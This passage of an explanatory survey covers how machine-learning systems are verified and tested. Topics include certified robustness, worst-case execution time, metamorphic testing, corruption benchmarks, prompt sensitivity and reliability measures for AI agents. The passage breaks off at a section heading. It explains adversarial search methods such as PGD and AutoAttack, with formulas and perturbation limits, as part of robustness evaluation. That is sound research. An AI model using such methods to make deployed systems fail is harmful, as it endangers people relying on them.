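For security-critical uses, *LipNeXt* (2026) treats even smoothing's usual error rate of below 0.1% as too high. It builds networks whose output provably cannot change quickly as the input changes. If no class score can change by more than L per unit of distance between inputs, and the top score leads by m, the answer cannot change within a distance of m/(2L). Computing this guarantee takes one run of the network and involves no randomness. *LipNeXt* extends the approach to networks with billions of parameters, but developers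 have to design the network for it from the start.

A certificate, like a metamorphic relation, does not show that an answer is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only answers that are both correct and certified.

### Limits on running cost

Running cost is often easier to bound than robustness because a fixed network performs the same operations on every input. The two-unit network needs four additions or subtractions, one multiplication and two ReLUs for every flower. An engineer can count a larger network's operations and memory in the same way, and the counts also hold for untested inputs.

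Some networks vary how much computation they do. *Orthogonalized SGD and Nested Architectures for Anytime Neural Networks* (2020) describes designs that skip parts of the network when an input seems not to need them. Running the full network is still the upper limit on computation, but the average saving is not guaranteed, since a series of hard inputs may need almost every part. *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations* (2020) instead divides a network into stages, each with a worst-case time, and the system can stop after any stage with a usable answer. If each stage takes at most 30 milliseconds and the deadline is 100 milliseconds, three stages always fit.

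A language model has no such built-in limit. It produces tokens until it generates one that marks the end, and its structure does not determine when that will happen (some prompts can delay it considerably). Developers therefore have to impose a cap. With at most N tokens in the answer,

total time ≤ time to process the longest permitted prompt + N × longest time per token.

If processing the prompt takes at most 1 second, generating each token takes at most 40 milliseconds, and the cap is 500 tokens, the answer takes at most 21 seconds. At $10 per million output tokens, the cap also limits the cost of the answer to half a cent. However, the cap may cut the answer off in the middle of a sentence, so a team should count truncated answers as failures when it tests correctness.

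### Worst-case execution time

To turn a number of operations into a time limit, engineers need the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time a program can take on particular hardware. *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) describes two ways to estimate it. Engineers can run the program on many inputs and record the longest time, but they may miss the worst case, which can depend on the processor's state when the program starts. Or they can use an analysis tool to calculate a safe upper bound from the compiled program and a description of the hardware.

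Modern hardware makes the second way difficult. Reading a number takes longer if it isn't already in the processor's fast memory, and several programs may compete for the same memory. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) tested a network using generated code without any branches or variable loops, so only the hardware could affect its speed. Over ten runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor, the first layer's time varied by about 1%, but the whole network took between 16.3 and 54.0 milliseconds. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee a worst-case time on these processors because their inner workings are not public.

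*DARIS* (2025) points out that running one network at a time makes timing more predictable but reduces how much work the graphics processor can do. The ordinary processor that controls the graphics processor can also cause delays. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), background programs disturbed the timing even when the controlling program had a processor core to itself. Moving the control loop onto the graphics processor reduced the timing variation by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three image networks. These measurements show a useful improvement but do not establish an upper limit.

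Engineers can prove limits on running time when the hardware is simpler. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a controller for a small self-driving car that had to respond every 100 milliseconds. On a processor built for timing analysis, the researchers proved that the controller always finished within 82.83 milliseconds. The proof required fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, and they could not guarantee the deadline with the more common floating-point arithmetic. Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, propose a faster processor with several cores, on which a compiler fixes in advance when each core may use the shared memory. The worst-case time for the whole network then follows from the times of its parts.

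A worst-case execution time (WCET) covers one run but not the wait before it. If each run takes at most W and at most k requests can be ahead in the queue, a request finishes within (k + 1) × W. This bound is guaranteed only if the system refuses requests once the queue is full.

### Whether validation still rests on testing

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that validation of learned behaviour still "relies primarily on empirical techniques, that is, testing". Engineers can verify conventional software using mathematical models of how each step changes the program's state. Sifakis sees no comparable models for learned systems, and argues that proofs of local robustness provide no basis for verifying the properties that matter, such as whether a car drives safely. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

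Sifakis does not think testing can make up for what cannot be proved. Engineers can measure which parts of a conventional program their tests have run, but running every unit of a neural network does not show that the tests have covered every dangerous traffic situation. Testing the hardest cases is not enough either, because a system that manages a complex junction may still fail at a simpler one.

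The numbers are also discouraging. Sifakis gives about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as the standard for safety-critical systems. To support that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, assuming that failures occur independently at a constant rate, a team would need

−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 300 million hours

without a failure, or about 34,000 years of operation. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and any change to the software could invalidate the result.

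Advocates of verification agree with much of this. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem but regard formal guarantees as essential for certifying safety-critical systems. Their competition also includes properties that go beyond small changes to one input. In one benchmark, tools had to prove or disprove that a safety condition holds for every state within set limits, accounting for both the controller and the motion of the system it controls. The winner solved all 12 cases, with six proofs and six counterexamples. It also solved all 80 cases on the stability of a drone controller.

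These results show that proofs can cover the behaviour of a whole control system, at least when it is small. The systems in both benchmarks have at most six state variables, and the drone's movements come from another neural network that researchers trained to imitate a drone. This imitation is one of the assumptions D in the formula D, S ⊨ R, so the proof holds for a real drone only if the imitation is accurate enough, which engineers still have to check by flying real drones.

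Sifakis's argument is stronger for systems that process camera images or language than for a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed. The controller has numerical inputs and outputs, so engineers can state exactly what counts as correct. Without such a specification, they can prove only narrower properties, such as stability under small changes in the input or a limit on the length of the answer.

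## Experiments that change the inputs

Most evidence about the robustness of large models comes from experiments in which a tester changes the inputs and records the effect on the outputs. These experiments work on models that are too large to prove robust and on changes that are hard to describe mathematically, such as a sticker on a road sign.

### How a robustness experiment runs

A robustness experiment follows the same steps as the flower app's blur test. The tester chooses inputs that the developers did not use for training, transforms them, and runs the model on both versions. The tester then compares the model's answers with the correct ones, or with each other if nobody knows the correct ones, and estimates the loss.

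The result depends on how the tester counts several altered copies of one photograph. Let x be an input with the correct answer y, and let t(x) be the input after a change t. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Average robustness is

A = the mean over all inputs x and all changes t of 1[h(t(x)) = y],

while worst-case robustness counts an input only if the model gets every altered copy right:

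W = the mean over all inputs x of the minimum over t of 1[h(t(x)) = y].

Suppose a tester tilts each of 100 flower photographs to ten angles, and the model misidentifies each flower at exactly one angle. Its average robustness is 90%, but its worst-case robustness is 0%. The average is the better guide for visitors who hold their phones at random angles. The worst case matters if someone can choose the angle to cause an error.

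Accuracy on images with common kinds of damage and accuracy on deliberately attacked images can also differ widely in practice. In 2023, Ghamizi and colleagues tested an ordinary network on the small CIFAR-10 images. It correctly classified 94.8% of the originals and 57.5% of the images with common damage, but none of the images in which an attack program had changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. A network trained to resist such attacks scored 87.0%, 71.6% and 49.3% on the same three tests.

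Three experimental designs are common:

| Design | Where the altered inputs come from | How the tester recognises an error | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | a rule for changing an input | the outputs break a rule that links them | average robustness, if the tester draws inputs and changes at random |
| Fixed set of corrupted inputs | a published collection | the output differs from the known answer | average robustness |
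| Optimised search | an algorithm that looks for failures | the output differs from the known answer | worst-case robustness within a limit |

### Metamorphic testing and NOMOS

Metamorphic testing can be used when the correct output is unknown. It changes the input and checks whether the new output relates to the original one as expected. *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation* (Wotawa, 2021) gives two examples: sin(x) must equal sin(x + 2π), and a chatbot's answer should stay the same when a synonym replaces a word in the input.

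The relation can also allow the outputs to differ. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, it should also refuse the same person with a lower income. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces NOMOS, a language for writing such rules. A k-safety property is a rule that takes k runs of the model to check, so the loan rule is a 2-safety property. A NOMOS specification has a precondition that limits the inputs, Python code that runs the model, and a postcondition that the outputs must satisfy. NOMOS turns the specification into a test program, which generates inputs and records every violation.

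One of their examples is Lunar Lander, a simple computer game in which a learned controller has to land a spacecraft on uneven ground. Lowering the ground gives the controller more time, so it should not land less often. The specification expresses this as follows:

- Take a starting position s₁, and create an easier one, s₂, by lowering the ground.
- Play ten games from each position, using the same ten random seeds so that chance does not favour either.
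- Count the successful landings, o₁ and o₂, and require that o₁ ≤ o₂.

This is a 20-safety property, and checking it does not require anyone to know the best way to land.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models that handled credit applications, criminal records, handwritten digits, speech commands, hotel reviews and the lander. They ran 5,000 test cases per property and found violations of 24 properties. The digit model had one property, that it should recognise a sharp digit if it recognises the blurred version, and violated it in about 22 distinct cases. The lander violated its two properties in about 3,460 distinct cases out of 10,000.

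The lander's starting positions came from a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs to find errors, so these counts do not estimate how often the models fail in normal use. To estimate average robustness, a tester would have to draw positions from ordinary games.

Passing a rule may also show little about a model. Six of the 30 properties had no violations, but for four of these the models almost never used the relevant feature. A credit model that does not use instalment size will satisfy any rule about how a change in instalments should affect the decision. Wotawa likewise warns that some relations are easy to satisfy and test only a fraction of what a system does.

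Developers can use the violations to improve a model. Christakis and colleagues trained the lander ten times in the usual way and ten times with extra practice from positions where it had broken a rule. They compared the version with the fewest violations from each training run. Extra practice reduced the number of violations in eight of the ten comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two.

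### Lazy testing

Running a model 20 times for one test takes time, and it costs money if the model's owner charges for each call. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) extends NOMOS with a tool called LaZ, which skips calls that can no longer affect the result.

Suppose that LaZ has played eight of the ten games from the harder position and won six, and has played seven from the easier position and won two. Before the next game, it calculates the range of possible final scores:

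o₁ lies between 6 and 6 + 2 = 8, and o₂ lies between 2 and 2 + 3 = 5.

The easier position can no longer catch up, so the controller has broken the rule and LaZ skips the last five games.

LaZ also tries different orders of calls on a small share of the tests and then uses the fastest. The order matters a lot for the blurred digits. If the model recognises the sharp digit, the property holds regardless of the model's output for the blurred one, so a single call is enough. LaZ skipped 47% of the calls for this property, close to the maximum of 50%.

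Isychev and colleagues compared LaZ with NOMOS on 32 specifications. Both tools found the same number of violations, but LaZ completed more tests per second on 31 of the specifications, with a median gain of 33% and a maximum of 60%. It was 2% slower on the other one, because working out which calls to skip also takes time.

### Fixed sets of corrupted inputs

If the correct answers are known, researchers can damage a collection of inputs once and publish it for everyone to use. The standard collection for image recognition is ImageNet-C, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes as ImageNet's validation set with noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults applied to every picture at five levels of severity. Most researchers use 15 of its 19 kinds of damage, which produces 3.75 million test images from the 50,000 original pictures.

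Because every model is tested on the same images, the scores are easy to compare. Each score is an average, usually with equal weight for each kind of damage. If a model recognises 80% of noisy pictures and 60% of snowy ones, its score is 70%. But in a garden where only one photograph in 20 shows snow and the rest are noisy, the same model would be expected to recognise 79% of them.

Developers can also prepare a model for a published test set. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on some kinds of damage did not make models robust to others. If developers trained a model on blurred pictures, a good score on blur is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle frost. Partly for this reason, researchers keep making new collections. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses eight collections, including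 one with 10 further kinds of damage and another with 12 kinds that take account of the three-dimensional scene.

Testing a model only on undamaged pictures does not show how well it handles damaged ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 kinds of damage, in which the accuracy of models that process both pictures and text was only weakly correlated with their robustness.

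### Several changes at once

An image taken outdoors may be dark, blurred and badly framed at the same time, but most fixed test sets apply only one kind of change to each image. Testing every combination of three kinds of change, with six levels each including "none", takes 6³ = 216 tests, so a model would have to classify 2.16 million images for a set of 10,000.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) try to predict most of these results with a small model trained on the results for every single change and every pair of changes. They include pairs because changes often interact. If changes acted independently, the tester could multiply the accuracies for single changes. A model that is right on 90% of pictures after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third would then be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% after all three.

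Arif and colleagues report an average-robustness error below 7% on five tasks, including traffic signs and pairs of written questions, with 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model. The largest error in one group of tests was 10.9 percentage points. All three changes in this group were at level 3 or above, so TestifAI had measured none of the combinations directly. A team that cares most about harsh conditions should therefore run at least some of those tests itself.

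Combinations of conditions are also useful for testing whole systems. Wotawa describes 319 simulated scenarios for an automatic emergency brake. Nine ended in a crash and 30 were critical. The time left before a collision showed whether the brake had worked, so the tester needed no metamorphic relation.

### When an altered input no longer means the same

Researchers disagree about whether images at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, level 5, still match their labels. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) follows earlier work in reporting results at this level, while *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the damage often hides the object. If one image in five is unrecognisable, even a model that recognises every visible object will score about 80%, and a tester may mistake the missing 20 points for a weakness of the model.

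Software can screen for invalid inputs, but not reliably. Arif and colleagues used Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which estimates how much a set of altered pictures differs from the originals. Some pictures with the same KID were recognisable and others were not. The thresholds that Hu and colleagues measured on people are a more direct test of whether an input is valid.

### Searching for the worst small change

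An optimised search looks for a change that makes the model fail. A widely used method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from the original picture and calculates how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel value. It then takes many small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = the point nearest to xₖ + α × sign(∇L(xₖ)) that stays within the limit.

Here L is the model's error, ∇L gives the direction in which L rises fastest, and α is the step size. If the changed picture exceeds the limit, such as 4/255 per pixel value, the method moves it back within the limit.

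When the search finds a failure, the failure is real. When it finds none, one may still exist. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness, while a proof of the kind described in the previous section gives a lower bound:

proven accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. To reduce this problem, the public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a combination of four search methods. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet with a limit of 4/255.

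*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested defended ImageNet models from RobustBench on the same 1,000 pictures, using both PGD and AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. The models date from 2020 to 2024, but the measurements are from November 2026. Five of the results were:

| Model (RobustBench entry) | Original pictures | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
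| ConvNeXt-S-ConvStem (Singh2023) | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B (RodriguezMunoz2024) | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| WRN-50-2 (Chen2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti2022) | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Swin-B (Mo2022) | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |

Even the best of these models fails on almost half of the pictures when a program may change each pixel value by less than 2% of its range. The choice of search also affects the comparison. Under PGD, WRN-50-2 is 2.4 points ahead of XCiT-S12, but under AutoAttack it is 0.7 points behind. (The latter difference is only seven pictures, so the two are best treated as equal.)

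The gap between searches can be much larger. In one experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues gave an undefended CIFAR-10 network further training on attacked pictures. Its accuracy was then 68.9% under a single-step search, 85.0% under PGD and 36.6% under AutoAttack. PGD takes many steps, so it should find at least as many failures as a single-step search. When it finds fewer, the tester has reason to suspect that PGD is not working properly.

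### The German method for traffic signs

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the company LatticeFlow combined realistic changes with a worst-case measure. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, describe the method, which proceeds as follows:

1. List the conditions that the system will meet, such as tilted signs, poor light and stickers.
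2. Express each condition as a set of permitted changes, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees.
3. Look for a permitted change that makes the model misread a sign it had read correctly.
4. Calculate the robustness score, which is the share of those signs for which no such change turned up.
5. Examine the failures for common causes, then improve the training data and add new conditions to the list.

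Berghoff and colleagues tried this on two networks that recognise 43 types of German traffic sign. One was pretrained on ImageNet and classified 99.0% of undisturbed signs correctly. The other was smaller, was trained only on traffic signs, and classified 97.4% correctly.

| Permitted change | Smaller network | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
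| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Same brightness change everywhere | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Different brightness changes across the picture | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |
| A small change to every pixel | 53.5% | 2.1% |

The high score for rotation is expected, since both networks had trained on signs rotated by up to 15 degrees. Stickers and uneven light, which are common on streets, caused far more failures. The pre-trained network was better under most conditions but had almost no robustness to small pixel changes.

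Combining changes usually lowered the scores further. In one test, the score was 94.7% for shifting the sign and 93.0% for resizing it. If these weaknesses were independent, about 88% of signs should survive both changes, but only 85.5% did.

Berghoff and colleagues trained both networks with few resources and expect car makers' networks to be more robust. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the method works than evidence that cars misread signs with stickers. It also deals mainly with natural changes, and a determined attacker would probably lower the scores.

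### Coverage and other hazards

In conventional software testing, coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. Researchers have adapted it to neural networks. In its simplest form, neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If test sets with higher coverage tended to reveal more errors, testers could use coverage to choose inputs without knowing the correct answers.

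In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in earlier studies, which had added attacked pictures to a test set and observed that coverage rose, without accounting for the test set's larger size. They started with 5,000 ordinary pictures, which covered 58.5% on one measure. Adding 5,000 attacked pictures raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary ones raised it to 64.5%.

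They then compared test sets of equal size for nine combinations of model and data. Measures based on which units the tests activate generally did not track the share of inputs that caused errors. A measure of how unusual the inputs are compared with the training data did better, correlating at least moderately with that share in more than half of the cases.

Later tests by Ghamizi and colleagues support the same conclusion. They divided 1,000 attacked pictures into 40 groups and compared each group's neuron coverage with the model's accuracy on it. If coverage is a useful measure, accuracy should be lower in groups with higher coverage. In five defended models, accuracy was instead higher in those groups, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93. For one of these models, lowering the activation threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 changed the correlation from 0.79 to −0.69. A measure based on distance from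 the training data did well on original and attacked pictures, but no measure was reliable for ordinary damage such as noise.

Ghamizi and colleagues also checked how often such hazards occur in research on testing. They examined 30 papers from leading software engineering venues, published between 2018 and 2022, and found at least three inadequately handled hazards in every one. The most relevant here are:

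| Hazard | Papers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Tested robustness only on undefended models | 22 |
| Did not use common baselines for evaluation | 22 |
| Relied on an unsuitable measure, such as the number of errors generated | 16 |
| Used models that were already outdated | 7 |
| Reused the same original inputs to retrain and to evaluate a model | 7 |

Reusing inputs is more common than it appears, because only nine of the papers retrained a model at all. The mistake also has a large effect. When Ghamizi and colleagues made it deliberately with one model, the model's measured accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.4% to 62.7%. The papers are now at least four years old, and newer ones may be more careful, but it is still worth checking how an older study obtained its robustness score before relying on it.

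### Rewording and reformatting questions for language models

A language model's answer can change when a user rewords or reformats a question without changing its meaning. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models still have this weakness, though they are now sensitive to other details, such as the requested output format and the available tools.

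Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured the effect for eight models on six multiple-choice tests. They made four kinds of change: altering words (typing errors, extra spaces or deleted short words), padding the question with characters such as quotation marks and line breaks, adding context such as a persona, and paraphrasing. For each kind, they report how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the most harmful variant, averaged over the six tests:

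| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models handled padding better than smaller ones, but did hardly any better with altered words. Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to performance, except for GPT-5. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions more uniform than people would have.

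Altered questions could have lost their meaning, so Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of every kind of alteration. Three experts also checked the kinds most likely to cause trouble. The question kept all the information needed to answer it in 99.8% of the judged cases, which means lost meaning cannot explain drops of six to nine points.

The scores mix average and worst cases. They are based on the most harmful variant for each test, not the most harmful wording for each question, so an attacker could do more damage than they show. But picking the largest of several measured drops tends to exaggerate the loss, because chance makes some drops look larger than they are. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models are now available. More reasoning may not improve robustness much. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose, but its average loss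 from altered words fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = variation between questions + variation between versions of the same question.

For most of the open models, about half of the variation was between versions of the same question. For the two commercial models, it was more than a quarter. This share can be about half even when a model's answers change on only a few questions. Suppose a model always answers 90% of the questions correctly and gets the other 10% right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 95%, and the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The versions account for 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 of this, or 53%. The researchers ran each version only once, so their calculation also counts random differences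 between runs as an effect of wording.

Wording can affect which model a team chooses. Among the six open models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks affected the ranking most, while extra spaces around punctuation had little effect. Some of these models may have had almost equal scores before the change, so a change in ranking does not always mean a large change in accuracy. Combined changes can be much more harmful. For Qwen3-8B, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to about 45 points, and the order of the changes affected the result.

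## Repeated trials and injected faults for AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, usually with a language model choosing each one, whereas an image classifier takes one photograph and returns one label. An airline's agent, for example, might look up a booking, search for another flight, change the reservation and issue a refund. The term has no standard definition, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

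A single accuracy figure leaves out much of what matters about an AI agent. The same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because a small difference in an early step changes all the later ones. The flight database may time out halfway through a run. One run may need three database queries and another forty, which makes the cost hard to predict. Errors also accumulate, so if each of 20 steps independently has a 99% chance of going right, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time.

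### Twelve measures for 15 models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, developed twelve measures for these problems, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks:

- **GAIA** has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.
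- **τ-bench** simulates customer service at an airline. A run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

The study plan included five runs of each task under identical conditions, and further runs with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, was set to zero where the model allowed it. Runs still differed, partly because a busy server processes requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes how it rounds numbers.

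The table shows the lowest, median and highest scores among the 15 agents, calculated from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What a high score means | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
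| | Mix of actions | runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | Order of actions | runs take the actions in the same order | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| | Resources | runs cost about the same | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy survives failing tools | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | accuracy survives changed data formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Rewording | accuracy survives reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
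| Predictability | Calibration | stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | confidence is higher for successes than for failures | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score | confidence is close to the outcome, run by run | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | few runs break a rule | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| | Harm | broken rules have mild consequences | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

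### Consistency between runs

Let p̂ be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. Then

outcome consistency = the mean over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)².

If the agent succeeds in four runs out of five, p̂ is 0.8 and the task scores 0.6² = 0.36. Three successes score 0.04, while five successes or none score 1.

Two agents with the same accuracy can be at opposite ends of this scale. For example, agent A might solve the same half of its tasks in every run and fail the other half, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task in each run.

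| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 50% | 97% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 50% | 3% |

An airline could find out which requests agent A can handle and give the rest to its staff, which it could not do with agent B. But B would be the better choice for a programmer who can run it five times and reliably recognise a correct result.

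Researchers call the measures in the last two rows pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability with pass^k. It also compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change to the agent, which can reveal an improvement from one success to two that would not show up in pass^k.

An agent that fails a task every time gets the same outcome consistency on it as one that succeeds every time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly but tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and scored 0.60. Part of this difference follows from the formula. An agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 for the least accurate agent and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. The measure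 is therefore most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy.

A small number of runs also inflates the score, because some tasks will have unanimous results by luck. If p is the true chance of success on a task and K the number of runs, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

Agent B's true consistency is 0, but it would score 0.20 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three.

This affects the published results, some of which appear to rest on three runs per task. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. With five runs of each, the nearest possible figures are 79.2% and 80.0%. The model's outcome consistency of 0.829 also matches three runs, with 21 tasks unanimous and five split two to one. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome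 consistency of 0.795, which matches 20 unanimous tasks. GPT-5.5's whole gain in outcome consistency over GPT-5.2 would then come from a single task.

Another reason to treat older figures with care is that the first version of the paper used a formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five. *New Paper*, a summary of that draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, therefore gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

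### Variation in method and cost

Agents can reach the same result by different routes, which makes their work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues compare both the mix of actions and their order between runs. Suppose one run searches, reads and calculates, and another reads, searches and calculates. The mix is identical, so its consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, which is a distance of 2/3 when divided by the sequence length of three. The consistency of the order is therefore 1/3. All 15 agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order. This variation does no harm in creative work, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out both measures where variation is welcome.

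For cost, they use the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

resource consistency = exp(−average CV over all resources).

The resources can include money, time and calls to tools. Suppose that half of the successful runs of a task cost 5 cents and half cost 15 cents, and that half take 70 seconds and half take 130 seconds. The CV is 5/10 = 0.5 for cost and 30/100 = 0.3 for time. The average CV is 0.4, so the resource consistency is exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67.

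GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, and a score of 0.61 corresponds to a typical spread of about half the mean. Costs on GAIA became less predictable as questions became harder. The Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on hard questions than on easy ones.

A budget based on average cost can therefore be badly wrong for an individual task. However, the measure includes only successful runs, so an agent that occasionally spends an hour on a task and then fails can still score well, even though its owner pays for that hour too.

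### Failing tools, changed formats and rewording

Each of the three robustness measures divides an agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its ordinary accuracy, Acc₀, and caps the result at 1:

- R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)
- R_env = min(Acc_env / Acc₀, 1)
- R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1), where "para" stands for paraphrased instructions.

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

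The first measure uses fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds. Software placed between the agent and its tools disrupts 20% of calls. About 90% of the faults are explicit errors, such as a timeout or a message that the server is busy. In the rest, the agent receives incomplete, malformed or empty data.

Most agents coped very well, and eight of the 15 had an average score of 1.00. But the test was milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injecting software itself retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a chance of success of 30%, then 50%, then 70%. The agent sees a failure only if all three attempts fail, which happens in

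0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has only a 35% chance of meeting even one such failure. Faulty data, which an agent could mistake for a real result, would reach it in about one call in 500. The scores therefore show that agents tolerate occasional visible errors, but reveal little about how they handle a long outage or a truncated list of flights. Even this mild test hurt one agent, apparently GPT-5.2, which kept only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA.

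A more informative test would raise the fault rate step by step until accuracy drops. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) takes this approach, with graded levels of infrastructure failure as well as repeated runs and reworded tasks. The idea comes from chaos engineering, in which companies deliberately break parts of their own services to check that the rest keeps working. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classifies error injection as accelerated testing, in which engineers put a product under extra stress to see its failures sooner. To estimate from such a test how often an agent will fail in normal use, a tester must know how common the injected faults are in practice.

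For the environment measure, Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of data but kept its meaning. In τ-bench, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". Most agents again scored close to 1. The researchers note that they did not test larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, as in the previous section's tests of single answers. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typing errors and missing words. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. This is probably because an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, while a web-browsing agent in GAIA that reads a question slightly differently may begin a different search and never recover.

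Some rewordings made the task easier. One original question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version named both France and Paris, so the agent no longer had to work them out. Such changes could hide some of the harm that rewording does.

### What the ratios hide

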